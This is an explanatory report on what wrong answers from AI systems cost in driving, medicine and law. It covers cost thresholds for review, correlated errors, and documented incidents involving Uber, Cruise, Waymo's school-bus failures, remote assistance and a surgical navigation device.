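# Wrong answers from AI in self-driving vehicles, medicine and law: what they cost and what it takes to catch them

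## What makes a wrong answer costly, and how is the cost worked out?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now drive taxis, mark suspicious areas on medical scans, draft court filings and score people for officials who decide about bail or benefits. They are often right, but a wrong answer may lead to a crash, an untreated illness, a lost case or money paid to the wrong person, so most organisations that use them assign a qualified person to catch mistakes. The value of this check depends on what a mistake costs, how often the system makes one and how many of those mistakes the person finds.

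An error, or wrong answer, is an output that is false, unsafe or unsuitable for the decision it is meant to support. This includes omissions, so a hospital discharge note that leaves out a drug allergy is an error even if every sentence in it is true. A miss is an error or danger that went unflagged, and a false alarm is a flag raised where nothing was wrong. The checker is the person or tool that reviews an output before or while it takes effect. Misses can happen at two levels, since a program can miss a tumour on a scan and the radiologist who reads the program's report can then miss the program's error.

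| | Driving | Medicine | Law and official decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine outputs | Steering, braking, speed | A flag on a scan, a probability, a suggested diagnosis | A draft filing, a risk score, a finding on eligibility |
| Who acts on it | The car itself, unless a person steps in | A doctor or nurse | A lawyer, judge or official |
| Time to intervene | Seconds or less | Minutes to days | Often weeks |
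| Can the harm be undone? | A damaged car, yes; a death or lasting injury, no | Sometimes, if someone catches the error early | Money and paperwork mostly, time in custody never |

The fields differ most in how much time people have to check an answer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates time-critical oversight, such as watching over an autonomous vehicle, from the slower, deliberative kind that suits medical and judicial decisions. Medicine involves both kinds. In one of the paper's examples, a program looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability. An emergency doctor may have minutes to act on the result, while a senior radiologist can audit the same case without time pressure. The paper lists both missed bleeds and unnecessary interventions as dangers.

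The harm can be physical (injury, illness, death), legal (lost liberty, a lost right, a penalty from a court) or financial, and one error can cause all three. A person arrested because of a false match spends some nights in a cell, may lose a job and has to pay a lawyer. Only the lawyer's fee is already an amount of money. The calculation below requires a single number for the loss, which is convenient but is also the calculation's weakest point.

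### When to act on a suspicion

Many of these outputs feed a yes-or-no decision that somebody has to make without being certain. Call the cost of acting when nothing was wrong C_FA, for false alarm, and the cost of failing to act when something was wrong C_miss. Suppose the probability that something is wrong is p. Expected cost means each possible loss multiplied by its probability, all added together. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) · C_FA, and holding back has an expected cost of p · C_miss. Acting is the cheaper choice when

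p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, it makes sense to act once the probability of a problem passes 50%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, that threshold drops to 1%, so it makes sense to act even on a suspicion that is very probably wrong.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this rule to clinical medicine in the 1970s. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives its usual medical form, 1 / (1 + B/H), which is equivalent to the formula above. B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, which is lost when the disease is missed. H is the net harm of treating a patient who does not have it. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that clinicians have not widely adopted the model because its thresholds tend to look implausibly far from the ones doctors act on.

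For example, scans for a suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, are often inconclusive, so a doctor may have to decide on blood thinners without knowing whether there is a clot. *Dual processing model of medical decision-making* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2012) gives a death rate for patients with a clot of 25% without treatment and, on the more cautious figure, 7.5% with it. Leaving a clot untreated therefore raises the risk of death by 17.5 percentage points. But blood thinners can cause life-threatening bleeding, and the worst-case figure for that harm is 5%. The threshold for treatment is 5 / (5 + 17.5), or 22.2%, so a doctor who puts the chance of a clot at one in four should treat.

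Yet according to the same paper, most experts recommend blood thinners only when the probability passes 95%. That threshold would be right if a false alarm were 19 times as costly as a miss, but on these figures a miss is 3.5 times as costly as a false alarm. Djulbegovic and colleagues attribute the gap largely to regret, since a doctor whose last patient bled badly will give the harm of treatment more weight than the averages justify. The doctor may instead know something about this patient that the averages do not include. Either way, anyone who acts on a threshold has set a ratio between the two costs, even if they never wrote it down. The same is true of an engineer who decides how readily a car should brake for a shape in the road.

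Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of running a test first. That gives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower one and treat at once above the upper one. The test is worth its risks only between the two. Checking a machine's output is also a test, so it has value only if the result could change what somebody does next.

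The rule has limits even in medicine. In *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi list the assumptions behind the original version, including that the patient has one possible illness and that an effective treatment for it exists. Patients also differ in how much they fear a bleed compared with a clot. Djulbegovic and colleagues (in the 2018 paper) account for that preference by adding a weight on harm to the formula, so two patients with identical scans can correctly have different thresholds.

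### What review costs and what it saves

Now suppose a machine produces N outputs. A share e of them is wrong, and each error that nobody catches causes a loss L. Without any review the expected cost is N·e·L. If a checker reviews every output, at a cost of c per review, and catches a share h of the errors, the expected cost becomes

N·e·(1 − h)·L + N·c

The first term is the loss from errors that get past the checker, and the second is the cost of checking. Comparing the two totals shows that review is worthwhile when e·h·L, the average loss a review prevents, is greater than c, the cost of the review.

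The idea is older than AI. Under the statistician W. Edwards Deming's all-or-none rule, a factory inspects every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of fixing a defect later. Otherwise it inspects none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) gives two of his cases. A television maker tested every circuit at $0.30 each, and a bad circuit cost $30 to fix later, so the break-even rate was 1%. Only 0.015% of circuits were bad, so the company was wasting nearly 30 cents per circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 of them. A department store had the opposite problem. A check cost $0.25 and a mistake cost $500 to fix later, so the break-even rate was 0.05%. Because 0.1% of transactions were wrong, it was worth checking them all.

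Deming's rule assumes that inspection finds every defect. That is reasonable for a circuit on a test bench, but much less so for a tired person reading a machine's fluent paragraph. If the store's checkers had found only half the mistakes, each check would have prevented an average loss of exactly $0.25, and the store would only have broken even. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), which covers software that reads invoices and bank statements, accounts for the checker's failures. Its condition is the same as the one above, written in different symbols. Lonkar concludes from this that no single confidence level can suit every field on a form, because a wrong payment total and a wrong letter in a street name cost very different amounts.

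In an invented example, a system produces 10,000 outputs, each uncaught error costs $50,000 and each review costs $30, so reviewing every output costs $300,000.

| Machine's error rate | No review | Checker catches 80% | Checker catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (200 errors) | $10,000,000 | $2,300,000 | $5,300,000 |
| 0.1% (10 errors) | $500,000 | $400,000 | $550,000 |

With the poor machine, almost any checker is worth having, because catching more than 3% of the errors earns back the $30. With the good machine, the checker has to catch more than 60%. One who catches 80% still saves $100,000, but a weakened checker who catches only half costs $50,000 more than having no checker at all.

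That result depends on the assumed loss per error, L, so it isn't a general case against review. The weaker checker prevents five errors at $60,000 each. Review would pay if L were $70,000 instead of $50,000, and in most of the situations that matter nobody knows L to within $20,000.

### Where the numbers come from

The formula treats h and c as separate, but in practice a checker who spends longer finds more errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error rises quickly at first and then flattens out. In its example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, so five minutes of looking finds about 63% of errors, ten minutes finds 86% and fifteen minutes finds 95%. If a missed error takes ten hours to undo and one found in time takes ten minutes to fix, checking stops being worthwhile once the machine's error rate falls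 below about 0.85%.

In this model, a sensible worker checks less as the machine improves, by just enough that about 0.85% of finished tasks still contain an error, until the machine's own error rate is lower than that. Up to that point, a better machine makes the work faster but no more accurate. The exact constancy depends on the shape of the search curve (the rate drifted when Lijo tried others), but anyone paid to get through a pile of tasks might plausibly choose speed over accuracy in this way. Overestimating the machine's accuracy makes the problem worse. A worker who believes that the machine errs ten times less often than it does spends about 12 minutes less on each task but, if the machine errs often enough, loses 33.5 minutes once somebody has dealt with the extra errors.

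A growing volume of output can also lower h. *Flow-by-Flow*, a 2026 paper on governing AI output, argues that if outputs multiply and reviewers' hours do not, either some outputs go unread or each gets a shallower reading. It cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners with fewer hours per application searched less, granted more, and granted patents that were less likely to be valid. An organisation may not notice that h has fallen, because it sees only the errors that its checkers catch. If the invented system has a 2% error rate, a checker with h = 0.8 logs 160 errors and one with h = 0.5 logs 100. The lower count could be mistaken for an improvement in the system, so the organisation has to measure h separately, for instance by planting known errors.

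The value of h often depends on several steps rather than one person's skill, and the success rates of those steps multiply. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. In the simulation, AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and a reviewer corrects 80% of the real errors flagged, so only 64% of the detectable errors are corrected. A fifth of the flags are false, and reviewers spend time on those and on corrections that fail. When the reviewers' success rate was 60%, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target through AI-only review; at 100%, 21 did. Combining AI with ordinary review raised those numbers to 24 and 27, partly because ordinary review can find kinds of error that the AI never flags.

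Checkers can also add errors. Lonkar asks for a count of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change, and Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases. This matters a great deal when the machine is accurate, because nearly every output the checker reviews is already correct. In the invented example with a 0.1% error rate, the stronger checker removes eight errors, but it would add about ten if it also spoiled one correct output in every thousand.

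Somebody also has to estimate e, the machine's error rate. Finding no errors in a sample does not show that the rate is zero. After n checks with no errors, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Lonkar calculates that a tester must check 2,995 items without finding an error to claim a rate below 0.1%. A machine whose true rate was exactly 0.1% would pass that test only one time in twenty, so a machine needs a rate well below 0.1% to have a fair chance of passing. Showing a rate below Lijo's 0.85% takes 352 audits with no errors. Justifying an end to review therefore requires a lot of earlier review by people able to recognise errors. Deming's "no inspection" similarly required sampling often enough to know that the supplier's quality was steady.

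### What the formula leaves out

Software errors are often correlated, meaning that they share a cause and one error makes others more likely, whereas all of the above treats errors as independent. In June 2026 the US road-safety regulator announced a recall of almost 4,000 driverless taxis run by the company Waymo, because their software could fail to recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures. *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (ABC7 Los Angeles, 2026) reported that the regulator estimated every recalled vehicle had the fault. Two more recalls followed in November, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. Each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo counted eleven closed-lane incidents in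 October and early November, with no collisions or injuries. Because the cars share software, any of them could misread a similar lane closure in the same way, while a human driver's misreading is limited to that driver.

Correlation between errors doesn't change the expected cost, but it makes very large losses more likely. In the invented system with ten errors expected in 10,000 outputs, the number of errors will almost never exceed twenty if they are independent, and an organisation can budget for that. If there is instead one chance in a thousand that a hidden fault makes all 10,000 outputs wrong, and otherwise every output is right, the expected cost is still $500,000, but it now comes from a small chance of losing $500 million. Few organisations could treat those two situations as equal, and the people affected by the errors certainly would not. Correlation also affects review, because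 a checker who understands the fault may stop the whole series after the first case, while one who doesn't will approve every instance. It weakens the clean-sample test too, since 3,000 trouble-free trips on open roads provide almost no evidence about closed ones.

However, a fault shared by many vehicles can be repaired in all of them at once, which isn't possible with the habits of 4,488 human drivers. Waymo had fixed one of the two November problems by software before it filed the recall notice.

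Using different systems helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) on a set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third for random guessing. More accurate models were more likely to agree when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. The study used exam questions and models that have since been overtaken, so the 60% figure may not apply to other tasks or newer models. It still suggests that a good model checking another may miss errors because it makes the same ones.

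Shared errors also matter to people whom many organisations judge separately. Kim and colleagues simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. With twenty employers choosing at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each employer ranked applicants with a language model picked at random from a set, around 20% got none. A second opinion helps little if it repeats the first one's mistakes. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan described the general problem in 2021. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result as showing that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each organisation that adopts it and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judges would.

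The calculation also leaves out who bears the loss. L is the whole loss, but the organisation that decides about review may bear only part of it, while the rest falls on a patient, a pedestrian or a client. If the organisation in the invented example bore $10,000 of each $50,000 loss, it would drop even the stronger checker at the 0.1% error rate, although that checker saves more than the review costs when everyone's losses are counted.

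Some losses have no price that people would agree on. Gouvernet and colleagues note that money saved is fairly easy to estimate, that the value of a longer life is much harder, and that every method of expressing such things is open to criticism. One option is to calculate how bad an error must be for a check to be worthwhile. The weaker checker at 0.1% is worth using if an error costs more than $60,000, so the people responsible can ask whether a wrongful month in custody is worse than that, without having to say how much worse. Lijo proposes a similar calculation for time. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it is worth having only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with. Lonkar instead sets maximum rates for critical errors, and a system that exceeds any of them does not qualify for automatic processing, however well it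 scores on everything else.

The last and perhaps largest omission is that a person could usually do the work instead of the machine. The formula compares only a machine with review and a machine without it. Lijo measures quality as the difference between the share of finished work that contains an error with the tool and the share without it, which can favour the tool. If unaided people made errors in 3% of the invented cases, the "poor" machine at 2% would save $5 million before anyone had checked any output. Rivers mentions Waymo's claim that its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That figure can be true even if every car in the fleet has the same trouble with a closed lane, and a decision about the fleet or the fault needs both facts.

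## What have the errors of self-driving vehicles cost, and could a person have stopped them?

Most of the evidence on driverless cars comes from Waymo, the self-driving unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

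| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Waymo estimates that its vehicles had 841 fewer crashes with an injury than the human rate predicts, including 55 fewer with a serious injury or a death. The 95% reduction in these more serious crashes compares about three Waymo crashes with about 58 predicted by the human rate, so one more crash would change it by almost two percentage points, which is too little to change the conclusion.

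### How fair is the comparison?

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes because an average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles, and human mileage includes the miles of all of them. If it counted crashes, a fleet that crashed exactly as often as people do would look almost twice as bad. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. Both the human and Waymo figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

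The last step applies only to the any-injury figure. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human rate to account for them. This adds almost half to the human rate. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

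Waymo's cars may have an advantage in the comparison because they stay on roads that the company has chosen and mapped, in cities with hardly any snow. Matching by place corrects for much of this, because the human drivers in the comparison use the same districts in the same weather. But the mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The comparison also excludes freeways, so the 95% figure does not cover the driving affected by the construction-zone fault behind the June 2026 recall. Waymo had restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes, and began to resume it on 25 June, according to the recall report published by NHTSA (2026).

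Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to compare fatal crashes separately, so it counts them together with serious injuries. By the rule of three, even 271 million miles without a death would only put the death rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is close to the average for all driving in the United States. As part of its response, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. It found that its software would have avoided all of them in the role of the driver who started the crash, and 82% in the role of the other driver. This is encouraging, but the simulation tests the software only on mistakes that people make.

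The figures also come from Waymo, which benefits from them. But NHTSA requires every operator to report its crashes, even very minor ones, and Waymo publishes the report numbers so that anyone can check the count. Peer-reviewed papers describe the method. Waymo still counts its own mileage, and the comparison would leave out a crash that one of its cars provoked without touching anybody, though police data also leave out vehicles involved in this way.

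The human average used for comparison with Waymo includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo argues that this average is what its cars replace. An insurance study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models, so old cars explain little of the gap. Nobody can make the same comparison with sober, attentive drivers because their total mileage is unknown.

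The objections narrow the claim but do not refute it. On city streets in these places, Waymo's cars injure people far less often than human drivers do. But the cars and the people who help them produced that record together, and it provides little evidence of how much those people contribute.

### What the person can see and do

"Self-driving" covers three arrangements that ask very different things of a human.

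| | Where the person is | What they see | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | In the driver's seat | The road, if they are looking | Steer or brake at any moment |
| Test vehicle with a safety operator | In the driver's seat, as an employee | The road, if they are looking | Steer or brake at any moment |
| Driverless vehicle with remote assistance | In an office, possibly on another continent | What the car transmits | Mostly answer questions and give advice |

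Driver assistance steers and brakes while the human remains responsible for watching the road. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is driver assistance, despite its name. The lawsuit *Benavides v. Tesla* arose from a fatal crash in which a driver using the company's older Autopilot system had reached for a dropped phone. A safety operator has the same controls as that driver but is paid to watch a system that is still in development. In a driverless car, nobody aboard has to do anything. Waymo's type of system is classed as Level 4 under the engineering standard, which means that within set areas and conditions it must handle its own failures and come to a safe stop without help.

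### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo from Uber's self-driving unit was on its second loop of a test route in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator in the driver's seat. The software had been driving for about 19 minutes. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash that followed. The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates crashes and makes recommendations but does not regulate.

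Uber's car was traveling at 45 mph when a woman began walking a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from roughly 370 feet away. It kept tracking her but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, the situation was beyond what Uber had designed its braking system to handle. Uber also designed the system not to use emergency braking just to soften an impact, and relied on the operator to do that.

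The operator was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer left 0.02 seconds before it. The car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash. A driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard needs about 200 feet to stop from 45 mph, and the car was that far from the woman about three seconds before impact. The road was dry and had street lighting. An operator who noticed her later could still have slowed the car, and people are more likely to survive a slower impact.

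The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It also blamed Uber for poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less closely when it has usually worked. Other factors were the pedestrian's impairment by drugs, her crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

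Of these parties, only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber, although the company had designed the system to rely on her as the last safeguard and had not made sure that she was watching. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

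After the crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing on public roads, and to check that each had a plan for keeping its operators engaged. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, reports in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the NTSB rated the response to both requests unacceptable.

### When watching may not be enough

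Uber's operator had time to act but was not looking. Crashes involving a smaller company, Avride, raise the possibility that an operator can be watching the road and still not have time to act. *Automated Driving System (ADS) conflict avoidance, driving behavior competence and assertiveness* (2026) describes an investigation that NHTSA opened in May 2026 into 16 Avride crashes in Dallas and Austin. The crashes involved property damage and one alleged minor injury, and an operator was supervising from the driver's seat in all 16.

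Avride recalled the software in 223 vehicles that August. In its filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (NHTSA, 2026), the company counted 21 incidents instead of 16. It said its cars could swerve or merge towards a vehicle in the next lane with little warning, leaving the operator "with inadequate time to intervene effectively". It also said the software made inaccurate manoeuvres "with high confidence".

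This is believable for a sudden lane change, but less so for some of the other crashes. NHTSA's reviewers, who watched a video of each crash, also saw cars fail to slow for stopped or slow-moving vehicles ahead and hit stationary objects that stuck out into the lane. An operator would often have longer to react to those, unless they were waiting to see whether the car would brake by itself. Even a good operator may wait a second too long, because taking over at the first doubt would mean constantly interrupting the car.

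The 16 crashes can't show how often Avride's operators caught dangerous errors, because they include only the cases in which the operators failed. If the operators prevented 1,600 other crashes, they caught 99% of the dangerous errors, and if they prevented four, they caught 20%. Avride reviewed its records of takeovers and near misses for the recall, but the filing gives no totals. As a remedy, Avride first limited the car's lane changes and only later added a collision warning for the operator.

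### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman crossing the street, threw her into the path of a taxi run by Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, and fled. The taxi, which had no one in the driver's seat, braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise said in its recall notice that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, after which moving out of traffic would have been reasonable. The woman survived with severe injuries.

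Perhaps no driver could have avoided the first contact. But a driver who knew they had just hit somebody would almost certainly have stayed put instead of dragging the victim. Remote staff could have known that the car had hit somebody only if it had waited for them, and it moved within seconds.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise had not made clear to regulators at first that the car had moved again. It stopped driverless operations across the country, recalled 950 cars, lost its chief executive and cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports, and $500,000 to resolve a federal criminal charge of filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after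 spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited growing competition and the cost of expanding, so the crash doesn't account for all of that loss. The penalties were a tiny part of what Cruise lost, and they were for how it had reported the crash rather than for the software's error.

### School buses

In most of the United States, drivers in both directions must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at such a bus and then drove around it, past its extended stop arm and near children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), based on a single media report. It reasoned that a fleet driving two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before.

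Waymo traced the fault to a software release in August 2025, according to its recall filing of 10 December, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software is designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The release changed how it predicted what other road users would do, so a car waiting for a school bus could determine that it was in the bus's way and should move on. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and had already installed a fix on every car between 5 and 17 November.

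Waymo's cars kept illegally passing school buses after the company announced its updates. Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November and asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo refused, according to Koopman. The district's total reached 19 incidents, including one in which a car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing, and Atlanta's public schools recorded six more, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

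A different kind of failure happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

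Here the human check introduced the error. The car was already acting correctly and would have continued to do so if the agent had given the correct answer, or perhaps no answer. The incident belongs in Lonkar's count of correct outputs that reviewers spoil. It also shows that adding a human check does not always make a system safer, since that depends on whether the human or the system is more likely to be right about the question.

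Five of the six vehicles that passed the stopped bus that morning were ordinary passenger vehicles driven by people, and four of those five passed before the agent answered. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent said "No" or what was visible on the screen.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, numbered RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had worked. Opening a query is not a finding that the recall failed. *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), on the news site Bot Mutiny, quotes the filing as saying that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo had finished installing the fix. NHTSA keeps the total confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Both statements can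 be true, because the failures could have continued through the winter and stopped in the spring. Waymo's vehicles could also have committed violations without being cited. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras.

Whether Waymo's cars are worse than people around school buses is still in dispute. Waymo said after the November fix that it believed they were better. Koopman's rough estimate is that they had been perhaps ten times worse. Other rough estimates suggest they were better than people. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a survey that put illegal passes in the United States at about 39.3 million in a year, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, which gives roughly 12 passes per million miles. Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin by June 2026. Even if only a quarter of those miles came before the district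 counted its 19 violations, that is fewer than four per million. But the national figure is an estimate of all illegal passes, while Austin's includes only documented ones. Violations per stopped bus encountered would be the better measure. NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters in December 2025, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but neither has published it.

Nobody is known to have been hurt in these incidents, so their direct cost has been small. Austin's tickets were $300 each, and 19 of them would come to $5,700. That gives a company of Waymo's size very little reason to keep its cars off the road for a few hours a day. Koopman says a human driver with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence, and suggests a points system that could force a fleet to suspend service.

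The incidents also show the limits of the overall safety record. Waymo says this behaviour first appeared with the August 2025 release, so the tens of millions of miles driven earlier could not have revealed it. A crash rate also excludes dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash.

### Remote assistance as oversight

Remote assistance is information or advice that a person elsewhere gives to a driverless vehicle. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any one time in February 2026, according to its *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026). That is about one agent for every 44 of the 3,067 cars in the December recall. The agents can't watch every car, and Waymo doesn't claim that they do. They get involved mainly when a car sends a request for help.

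This limits the errors that remote agents can catch. A car can request help when its software registers uncertainty, but not when the software has high confidence in a wrong decision, which appears to be what happened in the first school-bus failures. There is also no time to request help when a danger appears suddenly. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph near a school in Santa Monica hit a nine-year-old who had run out between stopped cars. The child reported minor injuries. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes the remote agent acting only after the impact, calling 911 and later directing the car to the kerb.

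The fullest description of remote assistance comes from the office of Senator Edward Markey, who wants federal rules for remote operators. He questioned seven companies and published the results as *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Only Waymo used staff abroad. Half of its agents worked overseas, and they needed a local driving licence but not an American one. Tesla's remote staff could take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo's agents cannot steer, and only its US-based Event Response Team can move a stopped vehicle, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

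Markey's office gives much attention to location and delay. A signal takes about 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a Waymo car and an American centre, and about 250 between a car and a centre abroad. That delay would matter much more to somebody steering remotely than to somebody answering a question about a parked bus. The agent who gave the wrong answer was also in Michigan, on the faster connection, so a lack of knowledge or attention, or a poor view of the bus, seems a likelier explanation than distance. Waymo screens its agents' driving history, criminal record, drug use, colour vision and spatial recognition, which can exclude unsuitable people but doesn't teach anyone to recognise an active school-bus signal on a screen.

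The companies also assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but on 12 January the car followed it. To see how much weight a car should give an agent's answer, suppose that half of the buses that cars ask about have their signals on, and that agents are wrong one time in fifty. After a "No", there is still a 2% chance that the signals are on. By the threshold rule for acting on a suspicion, the car should then proceed only if an illegal pass is less than 49 times as bad as a needless wait. The ratio is debatable because most illegal passes hurt nobody, but Texas law prohibits the pass outright and the wait is usually short. A stricter design would let an agent's answer keep a car stopped but never release it while its own sensors still detected a stop arm.

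Waiting also causes problems, though. During a power cut in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled at intersections and blocked emergency vehicles. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo by hand. School Bus Fleet reports both cases and at least six similar ones in which emergency crews had to step in. If cars always waited for certainty before moving, there would be more such cases, so the companies have good reason to want a person who can tell a car that it is safe to go.

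At present, only the companies can calculate whether their remote staff do more good than harm. All seven refused to tell Markey's office how often those staff step in. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the wrong answer in Austin was one in a hundred or one in a million.

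## How do errors by medical AI reach patients?

Unlike a self-driving car, most medical AI gives people information instead of acting on its own. A wrong answer therefore does harm when a surgeon, another doctor or the patient acts on it, or fails to act because of it. That person is usually also the last one who could catch the error, and how much they can check depends on the kind of tool.

| Route | What the checker sees | When they could catch the error |
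|---|---|---|
| A device guides a surgeon | A position on a screen, and whatever anatomy is in view | Before the next movement of the instrument |
| An alert or image reader misses disease | The scan itself, if there is one; with an alert, often nothing | Minutes to days, until the illness shows itself |
| A language model advises a clinician | The advice and the patient's record | Before the clinician acts on it |
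| A chatbot advises a patient | The answer and the patient's own symptoms | Any time before the emergency, if the patient knows what to look for |

### A device that guides a surgeon

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to the system in 2021, when it had been on the market for about three years. Before then, the US Food and Drug Administration had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has since received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025, and most allege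 that the system gave surgeons the wrong location for their instruments.

Two of the injured patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain, and both are suing in Texas. In one case, the patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If that is right, nothing the surgeon could see contradicted the screen until the artery was damaged. The stroke became apparent only after the patient had left the hospital. The other lawsuit claims that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology.

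Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the company in 2024, told Reuters there was "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the injuries and either the device or its AI. Integra said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

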